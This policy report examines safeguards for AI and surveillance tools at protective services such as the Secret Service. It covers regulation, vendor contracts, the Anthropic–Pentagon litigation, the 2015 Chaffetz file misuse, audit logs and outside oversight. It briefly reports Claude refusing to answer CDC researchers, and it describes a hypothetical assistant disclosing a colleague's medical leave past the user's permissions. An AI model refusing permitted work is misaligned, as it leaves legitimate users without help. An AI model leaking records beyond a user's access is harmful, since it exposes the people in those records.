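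South Korea's act took effect in January 2026. It also uses the term "high-impact AI", which includes the analysis of faces and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, keep documents and ensure human supervision. The act has no general ban on live facial recognition.

The act exempts AI used only for national defence or security and leaves the details to a presidential decree. The Presidential Security Service would have a good case for exempting its closed chatbot. Even without the exemption, using it to look up how guards secured a stadium last year doesn't resemble the uses on the high-impact list. The act could still influence what the service buys, because state bodies that want a high-impact product must give priority to those that have undergone an impact assessment.

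| Rule | What it would cover | What it would not cover | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Ordinary Secret Service tools, with extra safeguards for high-impact ones | National security systems; qualifying pilots are exempt from most safeguards | In force |
| EU limits on live identification | Police guards searching for faces in public | Systems used exclusively for national security | In force |
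| EU high-risk duties | Most police face recognition and some risk assessments of people | Systems used exclusively for national security | Start in December 2027 |
| South Korean act | Mainly companies that provide high-impact AI | Systems used only for defence or security, as set by decree | In force |

### What a contract can add

A service can also set conditions in its contracts, including for systems that these rules exempt. OMB's companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance, risks and effectiveness, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Contracts for high-impact tools must also meet the minimum practices in M-25-21.

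A protective service's contract should first guarantee access to the logs. If a vendor hosts the face search system, its computers may hold the only record of who searched for whom. The agency needs a complete copy in a format it can read without the vendor's software, and the right to show it to an auditor.

The agency also needs the right to test the product on its own data and to share the results. Vought advises agencies to make sure vendors don't train their systems on the test data. A system trained on the test photographs can score well on them and still do badly at the gate, so the agency should keep some photographs secret from the vendor.

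Notice of changes matters because an update can alter how a system behaves without changing anything that officers see. If a new version of a face recognition program gives everyone slightly higher similarity scores, the agency's existing match threshold will produce more false alerts. The contract could require the vendor to announce each update and keep the old version running until the agency has tested the new one. Urgent security fixes would need a faster procedure.

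A second supplier protects the service if the first one fails, raises its price or withdraws. This is expensive, because officers must train on both products and technicians must maintain both. It helps only if the service can move its data, so Vought recommends contract terms that prevent dependence on one vendor and favour products that work with others. The service should check that the second supplier isn't reselling the first one's model.

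Finally, a contract can list permitted uses. For example, a service buying a face search tool could limit its own staff to searching for people in open threat cases. The supplier may want limits too.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a disagreement over such limits led to a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

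American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

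In January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions on use. These threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

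Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within days, Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks to cut off all of the department's users from Anthropic's tools. The court's account doesn't mention the Secret Service, which is part of the department. A second supplier would be a good safeguard, because any Secret Service staff who relied on Claude could have lost it over a dispute they had no part in.

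The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found no sign that Anthropic would do so. Anthropic couldn't reach, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. A senior Pentagon official had also written to Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

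The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government two to one on September 25 under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant harm. It was enough that Hegseth could reasonably worry about Claude failing during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law too required malicious intent.

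The different laws explain much of the split, but the courts also read the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit cited a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The California judge concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term.

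As of late 2026, the California court's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation, but the second is in force and lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The second designation concerns Pentagon contracts, so it doesn't in itself stop the Secret Service from buying Claude.

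### Who should decide what is a permitted use?

The democratic argument for the government is that voters can remove a president and their representatives can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. On this view, a supplier that forbids a use the legislature has allowed is replacing the public's decision with its own. Hegseth made this argument when he accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

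Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, claimed that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. This would be unworkable in protective work, where an officer may have only 15 seconds to approve an interception.

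On the other side, companies can normally decide what to sell, and a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. A limit based on reliability is like a crane's maximum load, which the maker sets without claiming control over the building site. A customer that dislikes the limit can buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The California court also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the case was not about whether it had to keep buying Claude.

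"Lawful" can also cover a great deal when the law is old. Agencies don't always need a warrant to use number-plate readers, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" of them might let a protective service record every car that visits an opposition party's office. The agency's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether this was lawful. A supplier's refusal could add a check that the agency doesn't control, much as an employee's reluctance does.

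It would be a weak check, though. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its limits, so it relied on officials to keep to the contract. The limits also applied to only one company's product, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The two sides' arguments conflict less if the supplier sets its limits before anyone signs. A protective service can then read the terms, decide whether it can do its job within them, and buy something else if it can't. After signing, the service shouldn't need the supplier's permission during an operation, and the supplier shouldn't be able to add new limits halfway through. For example, a company could refuse to sell a tool for tracking protesters, but once it had supplied a drone defence, it couldn't switch it off because it disliked the president.

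This doesn't help if every capable supplier refuses the same lawful use. Congress should then decide, after a public debate, whether to compel a company to provide the tool. The government seems more likely to find a willing supplier, as large customers usually can. In that case, the other suppliers' limits protect nobody, and the people on camera depend on the law and the agency's own rules.

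## Preventing misuse by operators

An agency's own rules protect people only if its staff follow them. In 2015, dozens of Secret Service employees broke the agency's rules to read about a congressman who was investigating it. Unlike the blockade in Seoul, this misconduct didn't start with an order from senior leaders.

### The Chaffetz file

On March 24, 2015, Jason Chaffetz, chair of the House oversight committee, held a hearing on allegations that two Secret Service supervisors had breached a crime scene, possibly after drinking. The hearing began at about 10 a.m., and by 10:18 an agent at headquarters had typed Chaffetz's name into the Master Central Index, a database from the 1980s that held records of criminal and threat investigations alongside those of staff and job applicants. The agent found that Chaffetz had applied to join the Secret Service in 2003 and that the agency had passed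 him over without an interview. The agent later said that Chaffetz had seemed so hostile to the agency's director, Joseph Clancy, that there might be a reason for it.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation into the Improper Access and Distribution of Information* (2015) describes what happened next. The agent phoned a colleague in Dallas, who opened the record five minutes later and passed the news on. Seven people had opened it by that evening, and 20 by the end of the next day. By April 2, when The Daily Beast and The Washington Post published the story, 45 employees had opened the record about 60 times, from offices across the United States and in London. Only four of them arguably needed to. Hundreds more had probably heard about it. Many of the 70 or so agents at a New York briefing for a visit by the Afghan president were talking about it.

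Eighteen senior supervisors knew about the searches or should have known. Four supervisors of that rank opened the record, though one, Cynthia Wofford, had a legitimate reason. Kathy Michalko, who ran the Washington field office, told her staff to stop. Nobody else there opened the record afterwards, but 25 people in other offices did. She hadn't told headquarters because she thought the problem was confined to her office. Wofford said that when she tried to brief the deputy director, Craig Magaw, he waved her away with "Yeah, yeah we know". Magaw didn't remember this. Another senior official, Ed Lowery, suggested in an email that someone leak the information. He later attributed the email to stress and anger, and the investigators found no sign that he or the recipient had acted on it.

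Clancy first told investigators that he had not heard a rumour about the application until April 1. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Addendum to the September 25, 2015 Memorandum of Investigation* (2015) corrected this. Two officials said they had told him on March 25, and several former directors remembered the subject coming up at a lunch with him that day. The investigators couldn't establish whether he understood that his agents were opening a protected file. Nobody took agency-wide steps to stop them until the press had the story.

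In the House Oversight Committee's *Chaffetz Statement on the Unauthorized Access of Personal Information* (2015), Chaffetz called the episode a tactic to intimidate and embarrass him. The first agent claimed to be only curious, and others saw nothing wrong with looking. Both accounts may be partly true. Most of the 45 were probably gossiping, but Lowery's email shows that at least one senior official saw the record as something to use against him. A legislator who learns that the people he oversees have read his file has reason to be intimidated, whatever their motives.

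Homeland Security investigated 57 employees and decided to discipline 41, with penalties ranging from a written reprimand to 45 days' unpaid suspension, according to NPR's *41 Secret Service Staffers Disciplined For Accessing Private Files On Congressman* (2016). The 57 included 11 senior officials, AP reported. Some of the 41 would escape their penalty if they stayed out of trouble for five years, according to Boyd in Federal Times. One agent admitted confirming the story to a Washington Post reporter. The Justice Department declined to prosecute him, and he resigned.

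### Why the safeguards failed

The database had individual passwords, a log of who opened what, and a warning screen. Yet *USSS Faces Challenges Protecting Sensitive Case Management Systems and Data* (2016), a follow-up audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, reports that 5,414 employees, about 86% of the workforce, could use it. All of them could see everything in it. This broad access was partly deliberate. The agency had copied names from its other systems into the index so that case agents could search in one place, which is useful if a fraud suspect has also threatened the president. But the same access let an agent in any office look up a congressman's old job application without a work reason.

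The National Security Agency found security weaknesses in the programs on this mainframe in 2007. The Secret Service finished moving the data off it in July 2015, four months after the searches.

The log was useful only after the searches, when investigators used it to establish, to the minute, when each employee had first opened the record. Supervisors had learned of the searches from the employees who made them or from office talk, and the investigators' timeline includes no automatic alert. When auditors examined the five systems that replaced the index, they found that the agency's audit policy dated from 2006 and that some systems had no list of events to check. Only 11 of 6,738 ordinary users logged in with an identity card, which made it harder to prove who had done what.

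Training also failed to prevent misuse. Employees had to acknowledge the computer rules every year and were told in the department's privacy handbook never to browse sensitive files out of curiosity. Some thought that looking was fine because it was "our database". One agent admitted that he hadn't read the warning screen. A warning that appears at every login, whatever the user is about to do, is easy to ignore.

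Chaffetz's record should no longer have been on file. The agency kept applicants' files for 20 years under a 1982 rule, a period its own records officer decided had probably been "just precautionary". Under rules it adopted in October 2015, the agency would destroy a file like his two years after closing it, but his details stayed in two of the new systems until the following winter.

The agency put all its computing under a full-time chief information officer and accepted the auditors' ten recommendations. Clancy said that it had also added controls on who could view personnel records. The audit came too early to show whether these changes worked.

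### Purchased locations and imitation phone masts

Two later audits found problems with surveillance tools. In September 2023 the inspector general reported that the Secret Service and two other agencies had bought and used commercial telemetry data, which includes location records from people's phones, without the required privacy assessments or sufficient policies. This procedural failure doesn't prove that any agent followed someone for private reasons, but a reviewer can hardly identify an improper search without written rules for proper ones. AI Analytics' *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* reports that one of the auditors' recommendations, a department-wide policy on such data, was still officially open on September 9, 2026, but cautions that this doesn't mean the department has no safeguards.

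The other audit concerned cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them and reveal their location. To use one, officers normally need both a search warrant based on probable cause and a court order under the law on devices that record whom a phone contacts. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023) reports that the Secret Service and ICE did not always get the court order. The audit covered cases from 2020 and 2021, according to The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says*. The official entry for the audit, *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* (2023), lists six recommendations. An agency can accept a recommendation by letter without correcting the problem, so the real test is whether later case files contain both the warrant and the court order.

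The simulators evidently worked without the second order. A manufacturer could build one that won't start until the officer enters the numbers of both orders. An officer could still invent a number, but that would leave a false entry that anyone could check against the court's records.

### What AI changes

None of these cases is known to have involved AI. The Secret Service's own privacy assessment of its newer Helix cameras lists tracking people's movements among the risks. The claim that an operator would use such a system against critics, and would find it easier than in 2015, is an inference from how the newer tools work.

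In 2015 the first agent had to think of a name and type it. An agent with a language model connected to the same records could ask which members of the oversight committee had ever applied for a job, appeared in an investigation or visited the White House, without suspecting anyone in particular. A camera system can be searched by place instead, to list the people who stood outside a gate on three evenings of protest. If it also has their number plates, one more search can find their home addresses.

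Fewer people would also notice the misuse, because an agent who gets a complete answer from software has no reason to call anyone. The gossip in 2015 harmed Chaffetz, but it also exposed the abuse, because the first agent called Dallas, Dallas emailed Washington, and eventually reporters heard.

AI can also let operators get around ordinary access controls. Suppose an assistant's account can read every file, and an officer who may see only threat cases asks it about a colleague's medical leave. Unless the software checks the officer's permissions before it searches, the assistant may tell him. A log of the records each user opened works well when people open them one at a time, but an assistant may search 10,000 records to answer one question. The log then needs to include the question, the names in the answer and the records the answer came from.

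### Limits before the search

Role-based access gives each employee only the data that his job requires. An officer at a gate needs to know whether the man in front of him is in an open threat case, but not whether that man once applied to be an agent. Role-based access would have stopped most of the 2015 searches, but not the second, because the Dallas agent's job was largely to investigate applicants. To stop that search too, the system would have to limit the agent to the applicants assigned to him.

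Narrower access can reduce capability, since an investigator may miss a link to a case he can't see. One compromise is for the system to show that a restricted threat file exists and whom to ask about it, but not its contents. This works poorly for personnel files, because the gossip about Chaffetz was that his application existed.

Next, the user should record a purpose. American courts test whether an official looked at a record as part of his assigned duties and had to look at it to perform them properly. The inspector general applied this test in 2015. A system can ask for a case number and refuse the search if the case doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. A user can still lie by entering one of his own cases. But the agents who said they saw nothing wrong with reading Chaffetz's file might have realized it was wrong if they had had to type a reason, and giving a false reason is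 much harder to excuse later than failing to read a warning.

A second person's approval takes more time, so it makes sense only for the searches with the most potential for abuse, such as searches for legislators, judges, journalists, the agency's own staff or everyone at a public gathering. Adding a name to a camera watch list should also need approval, because the cameras will then search for that person repeatedly. The approver shouldn't be the searcher's supervisor, since some supervisors in 2015 were reading the file themselves.

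The agency's privacy officer would be an obvious choice of approver, but in 2015 that officer spent half the week on freedom of information requests and ranked several levels below the director. An approver with no time to review will approve everything, like an officer who accepts every drone alert.

### Logs that operators can't edit

An audit log records who used a system, when, for what stated purpose and with what result. The people it might incriminate, including the system's administrators, shouldn't be able to change it. The usual solution is to copy each entry immediately to a separate computer with different administrators.

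Software can also make tampering visible by giving each entry a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an entry, its code and all later codes no longer match. An administrator with full control could recompute those codes, so the agency should send the latest code to an outside body every day. The administrator would then have to alter that body's copy as well.

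These methods protect existing log entries, but they can't record what happens elsewhere. An officer can photograph the screen, or text a picture of a face to a friend at another agency. After the Butler shooting, the DHS Office of Inspector General told the department's secretary that Secret Service managers had left staff with no choice but to use personal phones for official work, which department policy prohibits without prior approval. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, commented in June 2026 that the important question is what "capability gap" made breaking the rule feel necessary. Likewise, if the approved system takes ten minutes to identify a man at the fence, officers will find a faster way, and the log won't record it.

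### How much to review

Somebody then has to read the log. Suppose a service picks 2% of searches at random for review, and an employee or group has made 60 improper ones, about as many as in the Chaffetz case. The chance that the reviewers miss all 60 is 0.98^60, or about 30%, so the chance that they see at least one is about 70%. For an employee who makes a single improper search, the chance that they see it is only 2%.

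A reviewer may not recognise that a search selected for review was improper. The reviewer sees an agent's name, a subject and a reason such as "threat inquiry", and may not know that the subject is the agent's former wife. The last column in this table assumes that reviewers recognise half of the improper searches they see.

| Share reviewed | One improper search: selected | 60 improper searches: at least one selected | 60 improper searches: at least one recognised |
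|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 70% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 78% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.8% | 95% |

The recognition rate of one half is invented, but a service can measure its own by planting fake improper searches in the log, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they report. If they report only two out of 20, reading more of the log in the same way would improve detection only slowly. The reviewers probably need more information about each search, such as the case file.

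The total number of searches affects the reviewers' workload but not these chances. If staff make 100,000 searches a month and each review takes five minutes, reviewing 2% of them takes about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job.

Random review is also slow to catch a sudden burst of misuse. Six people opened Chaffetz's record without a good reason on the first day, and even a same-day review of 2% would have had only an 11% chance of selecting at least one of them. Targeted review does much better. For example, a program could send an alert whenever three people open the same applicant's file in one day. In the Chaffetz case, the alert would have gone out at 2:23 that afternoon, nine days before the story appeared.

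That rule is easy to invent in hindsight. More general rules include checking searches for people in the news, searches for colleagues, and searches that don't fit the user's cases. Software can apply such rules to every search, and a language model might help reviewers by comparing the stated reason with the case file. The model would make mistakes, so a person should read the file before anyone accuses an employee.

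Random review is still needed alongside targeted review, because staff will learn to avoid triggering some of the targeting rules but can't avoid a random draw. The draw has to include senior officials and administrators, and alerts have to reach someone outside the unit concerned. An alert at 2:23 p.m. would have done little good if it had gone to a supervisor who also wanted to read the file.

### Deletion, reporting and punishment

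Each kind of data should have a deletion date, and software should enforce it. Four of the five systems that replaced the index could neither delete records automatically nor warn staff that a record was due for deletion, so employees had to check files one by one. Some of those checks are necessary, because a court case may require the agency to keep a record longer. Old threat files can also be valuable, since a man who wrote to one president may write to the next. The agency can justify keeping these files for a long time much more easily than it can justify keeping a rejected job application or a video of people walking past.

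With AI, deleting the original isn't always enough, because the face template, the search index and any summary the software wrote may survive. The audit log should be kept longer than the data but contain as little personal information as possible. The Chaffetz investigators worked from April to August 2015, and a 90-day log would have expired before they finished.

Colleagues sometimes see misuse that no log records, and they need a safe way to report it. Several of the 2015 searchers reported themselves to a supervisor, and the reports went no further. A channel straight to the inspector general avoids this, if the law protects those who use it from retaliation. It should be open to contractors too. When an AI system does work that used to pass through several people, the technician who maintains it may be the only other person to see an odd request.

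How well sanctions deter misuse also depends on the chance of getting caught. In 2015 the agency's standard penalty was three days' suspension for unauthorised computer use and seven days' for disclosing private information, rising to dismissal in serious cases. If 2% of searches are reviewed and reviewers recognise every improper one, a single improper search carries a 2% chance of a three-day suspension, an average of half an hour. Most agents presumably fear for their careers more than for half an hour's pay, but reviewing more searches is still probably a better deterrent than longer suspensions, which employees who expect to escape notice will ignore. Supervisors who know about improper searches and do nothing should also face penalties, because one firm instruction in Washington was enough to stop the searches there.

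All of these safeguards work best against ordinary employees. They do less against a chief who orders the search himself and controls the reviewers.

### Access in an emergency

Some searches are too urgent to wait for a second official. Suppose a guard recognises a man arriving at the hotel where a minister is about to speak, but can't remember from where, and the man's file is restricted. If the guard has to find that official before opening the file, the guard may learn too late that the man has a history of violence.

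Hospitals have a similar problem with restricted patient records, and many solve it with break-glass access. In a protective service, a guard would press an emergency button, choose a reason from a short list and see the file immediately, while the system notified a reviewer outside his unit. He could see only one person's file, his access would expire after an hour, and he could not export anything or change the log. The next day he would explain what he had needed and why, and the reviewer would compare his account with the log, the duty roster and the radio traffic. Because the review happens afterward, it would not delay the protection.

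Guards might start to press the emergency access button whenever ordinary approval is tedious, so the service should review every use instead of a sample. If there are 200 uses a month and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a month. If one unit accounts for 150 of the 200, either its staff are abusing the button or their ordinary permissions are too narrow, and the second problem is easy to fix.

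A later review can't make anyone forget what he has read. The harm from one guard seeing one file is usually small enough to accept, but a list of everyone at a demonstration can be shared widely before the next morning. The emergency button therefore shouldn't produce such lists. Guards looking for an armed man in a crowd can search the cameras for him without identifying everyone else.

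## Oversight by legislatures, courts and auditors

If the head of a protective service wants an improper search and controls the people who review searches, only someone outside the service can stop it. Several bodies in the United States could do so, but they differ in their powers and in how soon they find out that a system exists.

| Check | What it can see | When it learns of a system | What it can order | How others can block it |
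|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's privacy and civil rights offices | What the service submits; complaints | Before purchase, if the service files a form | Privacy office: an assessment. Civil rights office: mostly advice | The service files nothing, or the department lays off staff |
| Inspector general | By law, almost all department records | Usually after deployment | Nothing, but can recommend changes and investigate crimes | The department delays access, or the secretary stops an audit |
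| GAO | Agency documents, data and interviews | Often years later, when Congress asks | Nothing, but can recommend changes | The agency agrees and then does little |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, some of it secret | Through briefings, audits or the press | New laws, conditions on money | Officials won't answer, or the majority doesn't ask |
| Courts | The evidence in a case | When someone sues, faces charges or seeks a warrant | An end to a practice; exclusion of evidence | Nobody can prove that the system affected them |

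### The offices that should hear first

Federal law requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys technology that collects information about identifiable people. At Homeland Security, the process starts with a shorter form, the privacy threshold analysis, in which the office that wants a tool describes it. Officials said in GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024) that the department's privacy office learns of new technology through this form. If nobody files one, the privacy office may not know there is a tool to assess.

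Helix, the Secret Service's camera system, got its own assessment only in the summer of 2026. The agency didn't tell FedScoop when it first deployed the system, so outsiders can't tell how late the assessment was. Biometric Update reported that Sentry, the face-scanning app, still had no assessment in June.

The delays go beyond the Secret Service. FedScoop's *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show* (2026) counted 24 assessments in 2024, eight in 2025 and none in 2026 by March, in the four categories it examined. When the Helix assessment appeared that summer, it was the department's only new one so far that year for law enforcement and surveillance tools. One assessment can cover several tools, so a low count doesn't prove that agencies skipped any. But the department was planning to award hundreds of millions of dollars in contracts for detection and tracking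 that year, so it probably still had tools to assess.

The public may also see less of the shorter forms. In December 2025 the privacy office ordered staff to mark all future threshold analyses as drafts, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure*, which relies on Wired's reporting. The label is meant to exempt the analyses from freedom of information requests. The department reportedly removed several privacy and records officials at Customs and Border Protection who thought the order was illegal. If a tool has no published assessment, its threshold analysis may be the only description an outsider could have obtained.

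The department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties was a weak check even before the recent cuts. Agencies didn't have to consult it about new technology, and its officials told GAO that they didn't know all the tools the department's law enforcement agencies were using. The office hadn't carried out a full civil rights impact assessment in about ten years.

In 2025 the department sent layoff notices to the office's staff. That June it cited the notices when it asked GAO to close two recommendations that the office check surveillance tools for bias. GAO refused because Congress had created the civil rights officer's post by law and that officer was still the right person to do the work. Both recommendations were still open in January 2026. The office also investigates complaints from the public. The cuts matter to anyone whom a camera misidentifies, because Helix offers no direct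 way to contest a match and a complaint to the office was one of the few alternatives.

### Two GAO studies

The 2024 study took 22 months. GAO sent a questionnaire to the Secret Service and the department's two main immigration agencies about tools they could use in public places without necessarily getting a warrant. The agencies reported more than 20 kinds in fiscal year 2023. GAO then checked the written instructions for each tool for six privacy protections: rules on what data staff may collect, what they may use it for, whom they may share it with, how they must secure it, how long they may keep it, and who checks compliance.

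GAO gave credit for a protection if the instructions discussed it "to any degree". Even by that standard, the Secret Service's policy on concealed body cameras covered only one of the six protections. Its counter-drone policy covered five and left out data security. A single vague sentence about retention counted as a rule, so both policies may be weaker than their scores suggest. GAO studied the instructions, not what officers did.

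The department formally agreed with the recommendation that every Secret Service technology policy should address these protections. But the agency argued that its privacy assessments already did so, and asked GAO to treat the recommendation as complete. It also said that when another organisation runs a tool, that organisation is responsible for following the privacy principles. GAO rejected both arguments because public assessments leave out sensitive details and don't tell an officer what to do, and because an agency remains responsible for how its own staff use someone else's system. The disagreement is directly relevant to Sentry, which searches databases that mostly belong to other agencies.

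The Secret Service later promised to finish the work by January 2026, but that month GAO still listed the recommendation as open and had not confirmed what the agency had done.

GAO's 2026 study of how the Secret Service learns from its mistakes took 15 months. GAO compared the agency's incident records with its protection policies and found that 25 of the 83 security incidents had led to policy updates. A higher share would not necessarily be better, since some incidents, according to officials, had revealed no fault in the agency's methods. The most common incidents involved trespassers, suspicious vehicles and disruptions such as a blocked motorcade route.

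But without written reasons for leaving the policies unchanged after the other 58 incidents, a later reader can't tell a careful decision from neglect. In 2015 a drone touched President Obama's motorcade in Hawaii. In 2016 someone flew one over the crowd at a Bernie Sanders rally. At the 2021 inauguration, agents saw several drones and didn't realise at first that they belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The agency then clarified which of its staff were in charge of drone countermeasures, but it made no rule about civilian drones. With written reasons, reviewers might have seen that the incidents formed a pattern.

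GAO also found that the agency had not reviewed eight of its 22 policies on advance planning within the required four years. One policy, for trips abroad, dated from July 2001. An agreement with the State Department's guards dated from 1991 and still described the Secret Service as part of the Treasury, which it left in 2003.

Homeland Security accepted the recommendations but complained that GAO had given too little context about the agency's efforts to keep its policies current. It said future incident reports would explain why no policy change was necessary. The same rule would suit AI. If a camera system misses a listed man and the service leaves the settings unchanged, someone should record why. The four-year review cycle is much less suitable for AI, because a vendor may update its software many times in that period.

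### An inspector general whom the department can shut out

The inspector general is closer to the Secret Service than GAO is, and has a legal right to almost all of the department's records. But the law lets the secretary of homeland security stop an audit or investigation involving information whose disclosure would, in the secretary's judgment, seriously threaten the protection of anyone the Secret Service guards, according to the text on GovInfo.

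A secretary who uses this power must give the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general must then tell the president and Congress whether he agrees. Inspector general Joseph Cuffari wrote to Congress on March 2, 2026 that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice, but that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work anyway. His letter, which Senator Gary Peters later released, lists 11 denials of access.

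One denial concerns a review that Cuffari's office began after the Butler shooting into how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats to the people it protects. Some of the information was in a restricted programme at another intelligence agency, which approved his access. He then needed Homeland Security's intelligence office to admit him to the programme, a step he described as purely administrative. The office had refused since September 2025. To stop the audit herself, the secretary would have had to explain her decision to Congress, but the office held it up by not acting.

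The department disputed his account. Its general counsel wanted more justification for each request and warned against "fishing expeditions". Kristi Noem, then secretary, denied blocking Cuffari and said he needed to provide details. The department has a point about privacy, because permanent access to a large database exposes many people who have nothing to do with any audit. But Cuffari replied that in one criminal case, giving the details would have revealed the investigation to people who might be connected with it. In other cases the agencies offered him extracts that his staff couldn't check for completeness. An extract would be nearly useless for auditing searches on a system like Helix, since an agency that wanted to hide an improper search could leave it out.

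The department paid $1.17 million to settle with a former deputy whom Cuffari had fired, according to Government Executive's *GOP lawmakers raise concerns over DHS report redactions, OIG cooperation* (2024). The settlement is a reason not to take his side automatically, but his list includes dates and system names that Congress can check. Noem has since left office, but the Secret Service's later dispute with Cuffari over its record systems suggests that the problem has continued.

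The DHS inspector general's office can still start new work. Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked for an audit of privacy in immigration purchases on January 29, 2026, and DHS OIG (2026) replied a week later. According to FedScoop, the office began an audit in February whose scope includes how the department manages and secures biometric data. The senators were concerned about immigration enforcement, so the audit may produce little information about the protection of officials.

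### The messages lost after January 6

On January 6, 2021, a crowd broke into the Capitol while Secret Service agents were guarding Vice President Mike Pence there. Later that month the agency reset staff phones during a planned system change, and text messages from around the day of the attack disappeared. House committees had already asked the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the Secret Service, to preserve its records.

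The inspector general did not tell Congress until July 2022 that the Secret Service had lost the evidence, although SC Media reported that his office had drafted an alert about the missing messages in April. An earlier report to Congress included complaints about delays at unnamed agencies but did not mention the Secret Service or the messages.

In August 2024 Inspector General Cuffari released a redacted report on the Secret Service's response to January 6. Two Republican lawmakers, Grassley and Loudermilk (2024), demanded written reasons for each redaction that the department or the Secret Service had requested. They noted that complaints about access had been rare in the inspector general's reports until March 2021 and common afterwards. They blamed the Biden administration, but Cuffari's complaints continued under Trump.

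As far as the public knows, the messages are still missing. No published finding shows that anyone deleted them on purpose, and the agency has described the phone change as routine. Senators have since asked the department, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), to confirm that it kept the records of Noem and her adviser Corey Lewandowski when they left.

A service that moves its AI system to a new vendor could lose an audit log in the same way. To reduce this risk, when an outside body asks the service to preserve certain records, the system's software could block their deletion until that body lifts the request. The service could also keep the old system until someone has checked the copied records.

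### Congress and its money

Congress can compel changes that auditors can only recommend, but it first needs information. The Secret Service's chief technology officer told a House committee in July 2019 that the agency had "serious concerns" about discussing protective face recognition in an open hearing. Biometric Update reports that he would talk only about the White House pilot. The agency had published an assessment of that pilot the year before, so the public learned least about anything else it was doing or planning.

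Congress has more leverage through funding. After the Butler shooting, it set aside an extra $231 million for protection, about 7% of the Secret Service's regular budget for the following year, on condition that the agency handed over information that congressional inquiries into the shooting had requested. Congress could likewise withhold funds for a wider launch of Sentry until the agency publishes a privacy assessment and gives the relevant committees the pilot's error rates. Such a threat is hard to carry out, though, because few legislators want to have withheld funding for protection shortly before an attack.

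Pressure from individual legislators can work without a new law, but the effect may not last. A data broker owned by the big US airlines sold flight records to immigration agencies until November 2025, when it closed the programme, citing pressure from lawmakers. A few months later, according to Mother Jones' *DHS Wants to Build a System to Surveil Americans’ Travel Records* (2026), the Secret Service asked companies whether they could provide passengers' names, flights and forms of payment in close to real time, to replace a commercial database it already used. The request was not an offer to buy, but it shows that the agency still wanted such data after one supplier withdrew.

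Congress can also push agencies towards more automation. The funding law of April 30, 2026 bars the Department of Homeland Security from spending certain border security money on surveillance systems unless they are autonomous, according to Biometric Update's *DHS funding law quietly advances biometric, surveillance infrastructure*. That rule concerns the border and doesn't bind the Secret Service, but it suggests that some legislators will want to speed up the use of AI rather than slow it.

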